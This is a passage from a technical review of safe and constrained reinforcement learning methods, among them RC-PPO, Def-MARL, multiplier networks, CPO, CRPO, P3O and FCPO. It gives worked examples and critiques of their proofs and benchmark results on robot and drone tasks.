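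On their simulated benchmarks, So and colleagues found that RC-PPO reached the goal safely about as often as the best baselines and cut cumulative cost by up to 57%. It swung the pendulum back and forth for longer to build up energy at lower cost, and in a wind field its quadrotor first flew downwind. They also trained PPO with a grid of reward coefficients, and RC-PPO did better than the whole frontier of results. This is stronger evidence against fixed weights than the F-16 experiment, which tried only three.

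So and colleagues acknowledge that their method can give the same value to two policies that never reach the goal, even if one is unsafe. When the goal can't be reached from a starting state, training may therefore not favour the safe policy. Their theory also assumes deterministic dynamics, which rules out domain randomisation, the common practice of randomly varying the simulator so that a policy will work on real hardware.

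Most tests of these methods come from the group that developed them. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It compares RC-PPO with the paper's own method, which has no budget input. The new method minimises cost in states where it estimates that the current policy will succeed with at least a chosen probability, and tries to raise that probability in other states. With the same number of training iterations, RC-PPO reached the goal safely in 62.3% of runs on a navigation task, compared with 78.5% for the new method, and in 74.0% on a fixed-wing aircraft task, compared with 88.7%. The two performed about equally well on the pendulum.

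When Pan and colleagues added 10% noise to the actions, RC-PPO was unstable at the same training length, so they also ran it for twice as many iterations. In their own tests with control noise, So and colleagues had reported that RC-PPO kept the lowest cost. Pan and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but slower learning is plausible because a policy that takes the budget as an input has to learn how to behave under every budget in the range, including many it will never use.

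### A team of robots with a shared budget

When several robots share a task, each one observes only its surroundings, but the task cost depends on the whole team, so no single robot can compute J − z. Zhang, So and colleagues prove that the robots don't need to compute it. In their 2025 algorithm, Def-MARL, each robot finds the smallest budget at which its own predicted worst violation is at most 0, and the team adopts the largest of these budgets. The small example shows why the search can leave out the cost term. For any z below 1, the best x is already above 1, so h alone is enough to show that the budget is too small.

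The theorem assumes that different budgets lead to different costs and that connected robots exchange their budgets. In practice, the exchange made little difference. Across six tasks with three robots, 97% to 99% of the robots stayed safe with or without it.

To allow for errors in the critic, Def-MARL searches for a budget at which the predicted violation is below −ξ instead of 0. In one task, raising ξ from 0 to 0.5 increased the share of safe robots from 93.4% to 100%, but also increased the task cost by about 25%. The designer is again trading task cost against safety by hand, although ξ has a clearer meaning than a penalty weight. Zhang, So and colleagues used ξ = 0.4 in all their main simulations.

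Zhang, So and colleagues compared Def-MARL with three fixed penalty weights and three versions of a multiplier method on eight simulated tasks. With a single set of hyperparameters, Def-MARL was about as safe as the most cautious baselines, and its task cost was close to that of the most aggressive ones. In the corridor task from the previous section, where the multiplier method had failed, all three agents got through and covered the goals. When the researchers ran a policy trained with 8 agents on 512 agents at the same density, 99.5% of the agents stayed safe.

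Def-MARL was also compared on small Crazyflie quadcopters with model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a few steps ahead using a known model of the dynamics. Three drones had to pass through a narrow corridor and cover three goals, from 16 different starts. Def-MARL succeeded every time. A central planner that controlled all three drones never did, because it sent only the drone closest to the goals. When it was given a goal for each drone, it succeeded in 87.5% of runs. Separate planners on each drone, with the same help, succeeded in 62.5%. Def-MARL also succeeded from all nine starts with seven drones in the same space.

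In another task, two drones had to keep a moving target in view without getting too close to it. With Def-MARL, they waited on opposite sides of an obstacle and took turns watching the target. They lost sight of it for 86 time steps on average, compared with 206 with the central planner and 251 with the separate planners. Def-MARL and the central planner were safe in all 16 runs, while the separate planners were safe in 7.

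These flights show that the learned policies work outside a simulator, but they don't compare the epigraph form with a multiplier, because no other reinforcement learning method was flown. Even with 16 successes out of 16, the true failure rate could be as high as about 17%, at 95% confidence. Zhang, So and colleagues also note that their framework doesn't account for noise, disturbances or communication delays, and that its theoretical safety guarantee applies only if training finds the exact optimum.

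### Conflicting gradients when the dynamics are uncertain

A *robust* CMDP replaces the single model of the dynamics with a set of possible models. It measures the task cost and the constraint cost separately, each under the model that makes that cost highest. These can be different models, which creates a new problem for the Lagrangian.

In *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024), Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues give an example with two models and two actions. If the policy always takes action 2, shifting slightly towards action 1 lowers the task cost in one model but raises the constraint cost in the other, and the two gradients cancel in the Lagrangian. Gradient descent stops there, although always taking action 1 would give a lower Lagrangian. They prove that this can happen even when the multiplier λ is optimal. It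 cannot happen in an ordinary CMDP because, with only one model, the task cost plus λ times the constraint cost is just another total cost.

The epigraph form takes the larger of the two terms instead of adding them, so the gradients don't cancel in this way. On randomly generated problems with five constraints, a bisection algorithm built on this idea quickly found low-cost policies that met every constraint, while the Lagrangian method failed to do so in some of the robust settings. The 2024 paper also claimed to prove that the algorithm always finds a nearly optimal policy, but the proof contains an error, and the main result is incorrect according to an erratum at the start of the current version.

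Gradient descent can also get stuck when the objective is a maximum. Where two terms are equal, every small step that lowers one may raise the other, even if a large step would lower both. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two models and no separate constraint. Always taking action 1 has a worst-case cost of 0.1, compared with 0.505 for always taking action 2, but descent that starts from action 2 and takes small steps stays near it. The paper also proves that finding a nearly optimal policy for a robust CMDP and deciding whether any policy meets the constraints are both NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve all such problems efficiently, whichever formulation it uses.

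The correction doesn't affect the result about the Lagrangian. The 2026 paper also shows that descent finds a nearly optimal policy if each policy has only one worst-case model of the dynamics. An ordinary CMDP has only one model, so the guarantee covers the inner problem of its epigraph form when the constraint is on an expected total cost. The guarantee also requires a policy stored as a table and a positive probability of starting in every state. It doesn't cover EFPPO, which uses neural networks and constrains the largest violation.

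## A separate multiplier for every state

A constraint that must hold in every state amounts to one constraint per state, and each may need its own penalty weight, or multiplier. Suppose a robot crosses two stretches of floor and chooses a speed u on each. The risk is u² and may not exceed 1 on either stretch. Each unit of speed earns a reward of 1 on the first stretch and 4 on the second. The best safe plan is u = 1 on both, for a return of 5. If a unit of speed earns a and the multiplier is λ, the penalised reward au − λu² peaks at u = a/(2λ), so getting u = 1 takes a multiplier of 0.5 on the first stretch and 2 on the second.

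A single multiplier λ that holds the average risk at 1 settles at 1.46. The robot then slows to 0.34 on the first stretch, where it uses 12% of the permitted risk, and drives at 1.37 on the second, where the risk is 1.88. Raising λ to 2 makes the second stretch safe but lowers the speed on the first to 0.25 and the return to 4.25.

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the augmented Lagrangian multiplier network in May 2026, say that a single multiplier usually leads to this mix of excessive caution and remaining danger. They also criticise methods that add up the violations in all states, but that criticism is weaker. If the penalty applies only to the excess, max(0, u² − 1), then any λ above 2 gives u = 1 on both stretches. In practice, though, λ must be large enough for the most demanding state, and it multiplies the cost critic's errors in all the others. At λ = 100, an error of 0.01 in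 a harmless state changes the objective by 1.

### From one multiplier to a network

The *state-wise Lagrangian* makes the multiplier a function of the state:

L(π, λ) = E[ V_R(x) − λ(x) (F(x) − d) ], with λ(x) ≥ 0.

V_R(x) is the expected return from x, F(x) is a feasibility function such as the cost value or the safety value, and E is the average over starting states. Training adjusts the policy to maximise L and the multiplier to minimise it. At a solution, λ(x) is zero wherever F(x) is below the limit and can be positive only where F(x) equals the limit.

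With only a few states, the algorithm could store a multiplier for each and update it separately by dual ascent. With continuous states, it needs a neural network λ_w(x), with weights w, that outputs a multiplier for any state. Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues (2020) had already used such a model in *Approximate Heavily-Constrained Learning with Lagrange Multiplier Models* for problems like fairness in ranking, where every query in the training set can have its own constraint.

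The model has to be flexible enough. Suppose λ(x) = w₀ + w₁v, where v is a car's speed and both weights are non-negative. The penalty term becomes

w₀ E[F(x) − d] + w₁ E[v (F(x) − d)],

which is the ordinary Lagrangian for two constraints, one on the average excess and one on the speed-weighted average. Individual states can still exceed the limit. Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026), in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, note that multiplier networks which are too small have the same effect.

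### Feasible actor-critic

Ma and colleagues brought the idea to reinforcement learning in 2021 with feasible actor-critic, which is built on SAC. The method limits the discounted sum of costs from each starting state. In their navigation tasks the limit was d = 10, which at γ = 0.99 corresponds to spending 10% of the time in forbidden states. A policy can therefore stay within the limit from every starting state and still regularly break the rule h(x) ≤ 0.

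The policy and the multiplier network train on the same Lagrangian in opposite directions. For a sampled state x, the multiplier's weights change by

w ← w + α (F(x) − d) ∇λ_w(x).

To keep this stable, Ma and colleagues updated the multiplier a third as often as the policy and started training it only once the estimated cost was near the limit. They compared the method with PPO-Lagrangian, with a Lagrangian version of trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO, a forerunner of PPO), and with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which restricts each update. They counted an episode as dangerous if more than 10% of its steps were unsafe.

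| Method | Point-Button: return | Point-Button: dangerous episodes in 100 | Car-Goal: return | Car-Goal: dangerous episodes in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible actor-critic | 17.1 | 3 | 7.5 | 8 |
| CPO | 25.7 | 73 | 18.6 | 77 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.8 | 52 | 12.5 | 69 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 20.5 | 66 | 11.0 | 47 |

The difference in dangerous episodes is large, but part of it probably arises because feasible actor-critic was more cautious overall. It averaged about 6% unsafe steps, while the two Lagrangian baselines averaged 10% to 12%. A policy whose average is at the limit will exceed it in roughly half its episodes. Ma and colleagues did not try the baselines with a limit of 6%, which would have shown how much of the difference comes from caution alone. The baselines also learned only from fresh data, while SAC reuses stored experience.

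*GUARD* (2023), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, removes the second difference by running both kinds of multiplier on TRPO. In three tasks with a goal and eight obstacles, the network did not make the policy consistently safer. For a simple point robot, the average cost per episode was 2.6 with the network and 2.1 with a single multiplier, at almost the same reward. For a walking robot, the costs were 4.9 with the network and 2.5 with a single multiplier, and for a robotic arm they were 7.0 and 7.5. The network earned more reward with the walking robot (45 compared with 33) and the arm (38 compared with 15).

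Ma and colleagues also present a theorem that, under convexity assumptions, the best return in the state-wise problem is at least as high as in the averaged one. This is hard to reconcile with another of their theorems, that when every start is feasible, a policy within the limit from each start is also within it on average. The averaged problem then allows every policy that the state-wise one allows, so its best return cannot be lower. Both theorems can hold only if the two best returns are equal. In the example of the two stretches, the best return is 5.83 for the averaged problem and 5 for the state-wise one. In the table, the method with the multiplier network has the lowest return on both tasks.

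Their most distinctive proposal is to use the multiplier to tell which states are feasible. A multiplier of zero means the state is well inside the feasible set, a finite positive one means it is on the boundary, and an infinite one means it is infeasible. In practice they treated any value above 2 as infinite, a threshold they estimated from the ratio of the return and cost gradients. In one episode the multiplier exceeded 2 as a moving block came close, and the robot turned and waited. The multiplier fell to a moderate value as the robot went round the obstacles, and to zero when the path to the goal was clear.

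Such readings depend on how long training has run. With a step size of 0.001 and an unavoidable excess of 0.1, a multiplier takes 20,000 updates to rise from 0 to 2, and until then the infeasible state looks like one on the boundary. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) nevertheless adds a state-dependent multiplier to PPO for automated driving and again treats multiplier values above a threshold as infinite.

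### Constraining the worst violation instead of the total

Yu and colleagues introduced reachability constrained reinforcement learning in 2022. It keeps the multiplier network but replaces the cost budget with a requirement on the safety value, V(x) ≤ 0. This requirement is much closer to the original rule.

The safety value is negative on a safe run, so it also lets a multiplier fall when the limit is zero. For the cart at p = 0.8 and v = 0.5, λ falls once the policy has learned to brake. Since each state has its own multiplier, very safe runs from some states can't offset unsafe runs from others, as they could with an average.

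Nobody knows in advance which starting states are feasible, so Yu and colleagues apply the constraint at every starting state and cap λ so that it cannot grow without limit at the infeasible ones. If the cap is high enough, the penalty outweighs the reward at those states, and the policy minimises its worst violation there.

They prove convergence to a locally optimal policy for a finite number of states and actions, provided that the critics learn much faster than the policy and the policy much faster than the multiplier. Their experiments have continuous states, which they list as one of the gaps between theory and practice. On a simulated quadrotor, the learning rate started at 0.0000006 for the multiplier network, compared with 0.0003 for the single multiplier of the SAC-Lagrangian baseline. This 500-fold difference suggests that the network had to be updated cautiously, although the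 two rates are not directly comparable because one step changes many of a network's weights at once.

On a double integrator, the learned feasible set closely matched the one computed on a grid. The quadrotor's task was to follow a circle that extended above and below its permitted altitudes. It learned to leave the circle where necessary and finished without violations, while SAC-Lagrangian earned more reward by violating the altitude limits. The evaluation used only four starts, all at rest, so it gives little evidence about fast approaches to the boundary, where a feasible set is hardest to learn.

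### How a network amplifies the oscillation

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method still oscillates and is sensitive to how the multiplier network is updated. A single multiplier also oscillates under dual ascent, but a network adds three problems.

First, an update at one state changes the multiplier at others. Suppose an update that raises λ by 0.1 at one state also raises it by 0.08 at each neighbouring state. If 100 states that all neighbour one another exceed the limit by the same amount, each multiplier rises by 0.1 from its own update and by 0.08 from each of the other 99, or about 8 in total. This is about 80 times as much as from its own update alone, so the penalty overshoots. A learning rate 80 times lower would fix this, but it would be 80 times too low when only one of the 100 states exceeds the limit.

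Even at a single state, the multiplier's response depends on its current value. Yu and colleagues make the output positive with a function called softplus, λ = ln(1 + eʷ), where w here stands for the network's last internal value. The slope of λ with respect to w is 1 − e^(−λ). A gradient step on w therefore changes λ by approximately

α (F(x) − d) (1 − e^(−λ))²,

whereas dual ascent on λ itself would change it by α(F(x) − d). At λ = 3 the ratio is 90%, but at λ = 0.1 it is 0.9%. A state that has long been safe thus responds about a hundred times more slowly when it becomes dangerous, and delay of this kind makes oscillations grow. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the steps, which changes these figures but does not make the response equal across states.

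The third problem is that when a penalty succeeds, it removes the data that support it. In the example of the two neighbouring states, the dangerous one might have λ = 2 and its safe neighbour λ = 1.6. Once the policy learns to avoid the dangerous state, that state no longer appears in the training data. The neighbour is 0.1 below its limit, so at a step size of 0.1 each update lowers its multiplier by 0.01 and the dangerous state's by 0.008. After 160 updates, the neighbour's multiplier reaches zero and the dangerous state's has dropped to 0.72, although the policy has not visited the dangerous state in that time. The policy may then return to it, and the cycle starts again. Stored experience delays this but does not prevent it. In Zhang and colleagues' set-up, the memory holds two million steps of a four-million-step run.

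### An augmented Lagrangian for the network

Zhang and colleagues' method makes two changes. The first adds a quadratic penalty at each state, so that the policy maximises

J_R(π) − E[ λ(x) m(x) + (ρ/2) m(x)² ], where m(x) = max{ F(x) − d, −λ(x)/ρ }.

Differentiating with respect to F gives an effective penalty weight of max{ λ(x) + ρ(F(x) − d), 0 }. The term in ρ provides the same damping as in the scalar augmented Lagrangian. It also maintains a penalty at states where λ(x) has wrongly fallen to zero but the cost critic predicts a violation. For example, if λ(x) = 0, F(x) = 1, ρ = 5 and d = 0.1, the effective weight is 4.5.

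The second change concerns how the multiplier network learns. The algorithm computes the effective weight as a target,

λ_target(x) = max{ λ(x) + ρ(F(x) − d), 0 },

and trains the network to reproduce it by minimising the squared error. After each round of multiplier updates, ρ rises by 1% if the overall violation is above 1/ρ, up to a cap of 5 that keeps the policy's gradients from becoming too large.

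The argument for regression is that it fits the values dual ascent would have produced, instead of moving the weights in the direction of a violation. However, where the target is positive, the first gradient step on the squared error changes the weights in proportion to 2ρ(F(x) − d)∇λ_w(x), which is ordinary dual ascent with a different step size. Only later steps towards the same target can undo the unwanted changes to the multipliers at neighbouring states.

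Suppose the target for the two neighbouring states raises the first multiplier by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. After one step the multipliers have risen by 0.10 and 0.08, after five by 0.36 and 0.27, and after 100 by 0.93 and 0.07. Zhang and colleagues take five steps per round, which removes little of the spillover in this example, since the second multiplier has still risen by 74% as much as the first.

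The multiplier's floor at zero may matter more. In a safe state with F = 0, gradient ascent keeps pushing the multiplier down in proportion to d, which also reduces the penalties in nearby states. With regression, the push weakens as the multiplier approaches zero. At λ = 0.05, with ρ = 5 and d = 0.1, the regression step is a tenth the size of the equivalent gradient-ascent step.

Park and Van Hentenryck had already trained a multiplier network towards a target in 2023, outside reinforcement learning. Wiedemann and colleagues, who discuss that method, got mixed results in their own tests of quadratic terms. When they trained a network to fit data with a function that never decreases, using one multiplier for each of 200 points, adding the quadratic term increased the number of runs without violations from 2 to 73 out of 100. On a harder problem from option pricing, where the multiplier was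 itself a network, the method with the quadratic term still violated the constraints at 0.11% to 0.15% of test points. A simple penalty did so at 0.03% to 0.06%, though it fitted the data less well. They were promoting a different technique, which had no measured violations in either test.

### Tests on eight tasks

Zhang and colleagues ran their method on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five random seeds and four million steps per run. The tasks included driving to goals, pressing buttons, circling inside a boundary and running under a speed limit. Of the seven baselines, four used multipliers with SAC: a single multiplier updated by dual ascent, one updated by PID control, a scalar augmented Lagrangian, and the multiplier network from feasible actor-critic. Because these use the same base algorithm, the comparison is fairer than the one from 2021. The other three baselines were feasible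 policy iteration, which updates the policy differently in different regions, and P3O and CRPO, which learn only from fresh data.

Plain dual ascent oscillated strongly with both a single multiplier and a network. PID control and the scalar augmented Lagrangian oscillated less but often earned less reward. On the button tasks, the single multiplier, P3O and CRPO badly violated the constraint, while PID control, feasible policy iteration and the older network were too conservative. The new method had the best overall combination of return and cost.

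These results appear only as training curves and a summary plot that rescales each task's costs relative to the lowest and highest in the comparison. The rescaled scores show which method was safer, but even the method with the lowest cost on a task may violate the constraint often.

An ablation replaced the regression with gradient ascent and kept the quadratic term. Training oscillated more, and return and safety were both worse. This is good evidence that the regression helps, whatever the reason. Zhang and colleagues did not test regression without the quadratic term, so the experiments don't show how much the network depends on having both.

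Heat maps of the learned multipliers look sensible in two tasks. Around an obstacle, the region with high values grows with the robot's speed, as it should, because braking distances get longer. The older network gave almost uniformly high values at high speed. Inside the obstacles, the new multipliers fall as speed rises, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the robot leaving sooner. These values are a sensible measure of how long a violation will last, but they cannot be optimal multipliers, because no finite multiplier is optimal where the robot is already violating the constraint. Zhang and colleagues call the multipliers well calibrated but do not compare them with a known feasible set. Yu and colleagues made that comparison for the double integrator.

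### What the convergence proof assumes

Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge to an optimal solution and that any limit of the policies is optimal. The proof assumes that the networks can represent every function exactly and that each policy update finds the exact optimum. It also assumes that return is concave in the policy and that F is convex.

Convexity fails even in simple obstacle avoidance. If a robot heading straight for a pillar can pass it safely by steering left or right, F is zero for both policies. Their average goes straight ahead and hits the pillar, so F is positive there. A convex function that is zero at two points cannot be positive between them. For ordinary CMDPs, theorists avoid this problem by describing a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. Zhang and colleagues say this approach is difficult to extend to a separate constraint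 for every state.

The proof has another gap when the limit is zero. It shows that no update moves the multiplier further from an optimal one, which assumes that a finite optimal multiplier exists. The earlier toy problem of maximising x subject to x² ≤ 0 has no such multiplier, even though it meets the stated conditions on return and cost when x is restricted to between −1 and 1.

The experiments require F(x) ≤ 0.1 instead of setting the limit at exactly zero. Zhang and colleagues say they do this to avoid excessive caution, but the change also restores some room below the limit, at least in states from which the policy can stay safe. The looser limit permits some risk. F is an expected sum of indicator costs, so if the policy has a 10% chance of entering a forbidden state on the next step and then leaves at once, the current permitted state has F(x) = 0.099 and satisfies the constraint.

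## Restricting each policy update to steps that keep the constraint

A running multiplier lags because it depends on past violations. Other methods carry no multiplier from one update to the next. They compute each update from the current policy alone, searching for a small change that should increase the return while keeping the cost within the limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known of these methods, CPO.

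### A small constrained problem at every update

Let Δ be the change to the policy's weights, g the gradient of the return, b the gradient of the expected cost, and c = J_C − d the current excess cost. CPO chooses the Δ that solves

maximise gᵀΔ subject to c + bᵀΔ ≤ 0 and ½ ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ.

The first condition keeps the predicted cost within the limit. The second defines a *trust region*, which bounds how far the policy may move. The matrix H is chosen so that ½ΔᵀHΔ approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ. CPO approximates return and cost as linear in Δ, which is reasonable only for small changes. The solution lies along H⁻¹(g − νb), so ν acts as a penalty weight, but CPO computes ν from scratch at every update.

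This removes the oscillation in the earlier problem of maximising x subject to x ≤ 1, where dual ascent circled the solution forever. With H = 1 and δ = 0.01, x can move by at most √0.02, or about 0.14, per update. Starting from 0, x reaches 0.99 after seven full steps, and the eighth step stops exactly at 1.

CPO also makes fast progress on the problem of maximising x subject to x² ≤ 0, where no finite penalty weight was enough. The linearised constraint is x² + 2xΔ ≤ 0, so the best step from a positive x is Δ = −x/2. From 0.25, five updates bring x down to 0.008, while dual ascent was still at 0.012 after a million. But at exactly x = 0, the cost and its gradient are zero, so every step satisfies the linearised constraint and CPO takes a full step towards higher reward. The same can happen in training with a limit of zero. If a batch contains no violations and the cost critic predicts none,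 the constraint does not limit the next update.

As an example of return and cost conflicting, suppose the policy has two parameters, H is the identity matrix, g = (1, 0) and b = (0.8, 0.6). A full step along g raises the return by 0.141 but also raises the cost by 0.113. If the policy is at the limit, CPO removes the part of g that raises the cost and steps along (0.6, −0.8). The return rises by 0.085 and the predicted cost stays the same. If g and b pointed in the same direction, this would remove all of g and the policy would not move.

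### When the small problem has no solution

A policy that is far over the limit may have no way back within one trust region. The step that cuts the predicted cost the most is

Δ = −√(2δ/s) H⁻¹b, where s = bᵀH⁻¹b,

and it cuts it by √(2δs). For a positive excess c, the problem therefore has a solution only if c ≤ √(2δs), which is the same as c²/s ≤ 2δ. (The paper's appendix has δ in place of 2δ because it leaves out the factor ½ in the trust region.)

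If c²/s exceeds 2δ, CPO takes this cost-cutting step without using the reward, which Achiam and colleagues call recovery. With s = 1 and δ = 0.01, the value in their experiments, one step removes at most 0.14 of excess cost, so removing an excess of 5 takes at least 36 updates. The first 35 are pure recovery steps, and only the last can take the reward into account. In the two-parameter example, each recovery step lowers the return by 0.113.

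The number of recovery steps depends on how random the policy is, but not on the units of cost, because c and √s scale together. If a policy draws its action from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a bound of δ = 0.01 lets the mean move by 0.14σ. A policy with σ = 0.05 therefore needs ten times as many recovery steps as one with σ = 0.5, and policies usually become less random as they train.

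Recovery may also never end. Near the lowest achievable cost, the gradient b approaches zero, and so does s. If that lowest cost is still above the limit, c²/s grows without bound. This happens with the cart when the limit is zero, because one in twelve of its starts is infeasible. In this case, a rising multiplier gradually outweighs the reward, whereas CPO ignores the reward altogether.

### How little the violation bound guarantees

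Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on the cost of the new policy. It assumes that the algorithm solves the update problem exactly, without linearising it:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, when the new policy chooses one action and the old policy chooses all later ones. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is 1,400ε. But with an indicator cost, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100 even if every visited state is forbidden, so the bound guarantees nothing once ε is above about 0.07.

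The bound can still be large even though the policy moves so little, which limits ε. Suppose that the divergence is at most δ in every state, and let A be the most that any single action can change the expected future cost. Then ε is at most 0.14A, and the bound becomes d + 198A. If an action causes one extra unsafe step soon afterwards, A is already about 1 and the bound is again above 100. With A at about 1, guaranteeing an excess of at most 1 would require δ to be about 0.00005. Steps would then be 14 times shorter, and removing an excess of 5 would take about 500 of them. However, δ limits only the average divergence over states, so the policy can change much more in rare states.

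This is a worst case, and typical updates do far better. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that provably stays within the limit by leaving a margin that grows with the size of the policy change. They chose the trust region instead because the provably safe update would take very small steps when γ is close to 1.

### Errors in practice

Sampling error adds to the error from the linearisation. In one of Achiam and colleagues' tasks, where a simulated humanoid runs in a circle, each batch held about 50 episodes. If the cost per episode has a standard deviation of 10, the average over 50 episodes is typically off by 1.4, which is ten times what a recovery step removes when s = 1.

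The cost gradient b can be wrong too. On the ant and humanoid robots, Achiam and colleagues had to give less weight to later terms when estimating how each action affects future cost. Without this, the algorithm overestimated the size of b, which made short corrections look sufficient, and it took unsafe steps.

Before accepting an update, CPO uses a line search to shorten it until the estimated cost meets the constraint. This corrects some of the error from linearisation, but it can't correct sampling error because the estimates come from the same batch used to compute the update. A first policy with random weights may already exceed the limit, in which case training starts with recovery steps to reduce the cost.

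To compensate for approximation errors, Achiam and colleagues added to the cost a learned prediction of whether the robot would enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps. This almost completely offset the errors. CPO then kept its cost close to the limit on all their tasks, while dual ascent often corrected too much or too little. On one task, the cost under dual ascent spiked at around iteration 350, after the robot learned to run. Most of the training curves for these results show the modified cost, which the algorithm was constraining.

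### The 2019 Safety Gym comparison and later results

CPO was much worse at meeting constraints on a broader test. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) compared it with multiplier methods on the 18 constrained tasks in Safety Gym, where the layout of obstacles changes every episode. At the end of training, CPO's excess cost was 59% of that of unconstrained PPO, compared with 2.6% for PPO-Lagrangian and 1.8% for TRPO-Lagrangian. CPO kept 78% of PPO's return, while the multiplier methods kept 24% and 33%, respectively. The researchers, including Achiam, the lead author of the CPO paper, called the result surprising.

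Most later comparisons come from papers that propose rivals to CPO. In *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022), CPO ended at a cost of 57.7 against a limit of 50 on one task and 0.73 against 0.5 on another, while PPO-Lagrangian met both limits. But in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), CPO met a limit of 25 on four of eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, while a PID multiplier met it on three. The large gap of 2019 therefore does not appear in every comparison, though neither method looks reliable.

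### Switching between reward steps and cost steps

*CRPO* (2020) takes an ordinary step to increase the return when the estimated cost is within the limit, and an ordinary step to reduce the cost when it is not. It always has a step to take, and it doesn't need to solve the constrained problem or tune a multiplier.

When return and cost conflict, each CRPO step to improve one undoes some of the progress on the other. In the two-parameter example, with steps of the same length as before, a reward step raises the return by 0.141 and the cost by 0.113. A cost step lowers the cost by 0.141 and the return by 0.113. To stay near the limit, CRPO must take four cost steps for every five reward steps. Its return then rises by an average of 0.028 per step, a third of CPO's gain at the limit. If reward steps and cost steps point in exactly opposite directions, the average gain is zero.

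With a limit of zero, a single violation in a batch switches the algorithm to a cost step. In the cart example, a batch of 100 random starts has a 99.98% chance of including at least one infeasible start, so the algorithm would hardly ever train on the reward.

### A penalty that disappears within the limit

P3O, the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2022, combines the two kinds of step in one objective. It maximises

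predicted return − κ max{0, predicted excess cost},

with a fixed weight κ. PPO's clipping keeps the policy close to the old one, so the method doesn't need H. The penalty is zero within the limit, and the objective is defined for any starting policy, so there is no separate recovery procedure.

They prove that the penalised update has the same solutions as the constrained one if κ is at least as large as the constrained update's multiplier. In the two-parameter example at the limit, that multiplier is 0.8. The multiplier is generally unknown, and κ can't just be set very high, because the algorithm evaluates the new policy on states that the old policy visited, and the worst-case error from doing so grows in proportion to κ. In practice, P3O rescales its estimates of how actions affect return and cost so that one value of κ works on different tasks.

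When the predicted cost is over the limit, P3O follows g − κb. In the example, this improves both return and cost only if κ is between 0.8 and 1.25. At κ = 10, the step is almost a recovery step: a step of length 0.141 lowers the cost by 0.141 and the return by 0.107. Once the predicted excess reaches zero, the penalty vanishes and the next gradient step follows g again. With a large κ, P3O therefore alternates much as CRPO does, but in smaller steps within each update. With a limit of zero, the true excess is never negative, so P3O becomes an ordinary fixed penalty, with the same difficulties.

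In its original tests, P3O had the highest return of the constrained methods on both single-constraint tasks. Its cost was 46.2 against a limit of 50 on one and 0.51 against 0.5 on the other. *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025) uses a version of P3O to train a humanoid robot to walk. P3O did less well in later benchmarks. In Sun and colleagues' tests, one value of κ evidently did not suit all eight tasks. P3O earned almost no reward on two tasks with goals and obstacles, and on a humanoid with a speed limit its cost was 286 against a limit of 25.

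### Putting the penalty inside a trust region

Feasible constraint policy optimisation (FCPO), Sun and colleagues' own method, adds a similar penalty to CPO's update problem. A slack variable lets the predicted cost exceed the limit, with a penalty of σ per unit of excess. Every update then has a solution, even when the current policy is far over the limit.

FCPO solves this problem by repeating three steps. It improves the policy using a multiplier and a quadratic penalty, adjusts the slack, and then adds the remaining mismatch to the multiplier. This is an augmented Lagrangian method with one important difference: the formula for the slack always keeps the multiplier between 0 and σ, the penalty per unit of slack, so the multiplier can't grow without limit.

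When the gradients conflict and the policy is at the limit, the exact solution matches CPO's if σ is large enough. When the policy is far over the limit, the multiplier reaches its cap and the update follows g − σb. With σ = 10 in the two-parameter example, this update achieves 99.8% of the largest possible cost reduction, so the reward still has almost no influence.

Sun and colleagues prove that the violation never increases from one update to the next, but their proof is for a more cautious version of the update than the one they ran. For a version with a trust region, they give a worst-case bound like CPO's, plus any excess the slack allows.

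FCPO met the limit of 25 on six of the eight tasks, more than any baseline. On the swimming task it earned 147, while no baseline earned more than 45. These results come from policies trained with one random seed and then evaluated with ten, so they give little evidence of how much training runs differ. Its cost was about 30 on the two tasks it failed, which involve driving to goals past obstacles. Raising σ from 5 to 40 did not bring either task within the limit, which suggests the size of the penalty was not the main problem.

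*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) also builds on P3O's penalty and changes its weight on a linear schedule during training.

### Removing the conflict between the gradients

The cone-constrained method of Hao and colleagues looks for a step that improves both return and safety, without a cost limit. It measures risk with the constraint decay function, but replaces the indicator cost with a graded score that is 0 in a safe state and approaches 1 as the violation grows. Let g₁ be the direction that raises the return fastest and g₂ the direction that lowers the average risk fastest. If they form an obtuse angle, the algorithm removes from each the part that opposes the other:

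g₁⁺ = g₁ − (g₁·g₂/|g₂|²) g₂, g₂⁺ = g₂ − (g₁·g₂/|g₁|²) g₁.

Any sum of these with positive weights improves both objectives if the step is small enough. The set of such sums is the cone in the method's name. The algorithm chooses weights that give both parts equal length. In the two-parameter example, with risk as the cost, g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−0.8, −0.6). The adjusted directions are (0.36, −0.48) and (0, −0.6), and the combined step raises the return and lowers the risk by 0.045 each. These changes are the same however unsafe the policy is, and the step reduces risk more slowly than a recovery step, which would lower it by 0.141.

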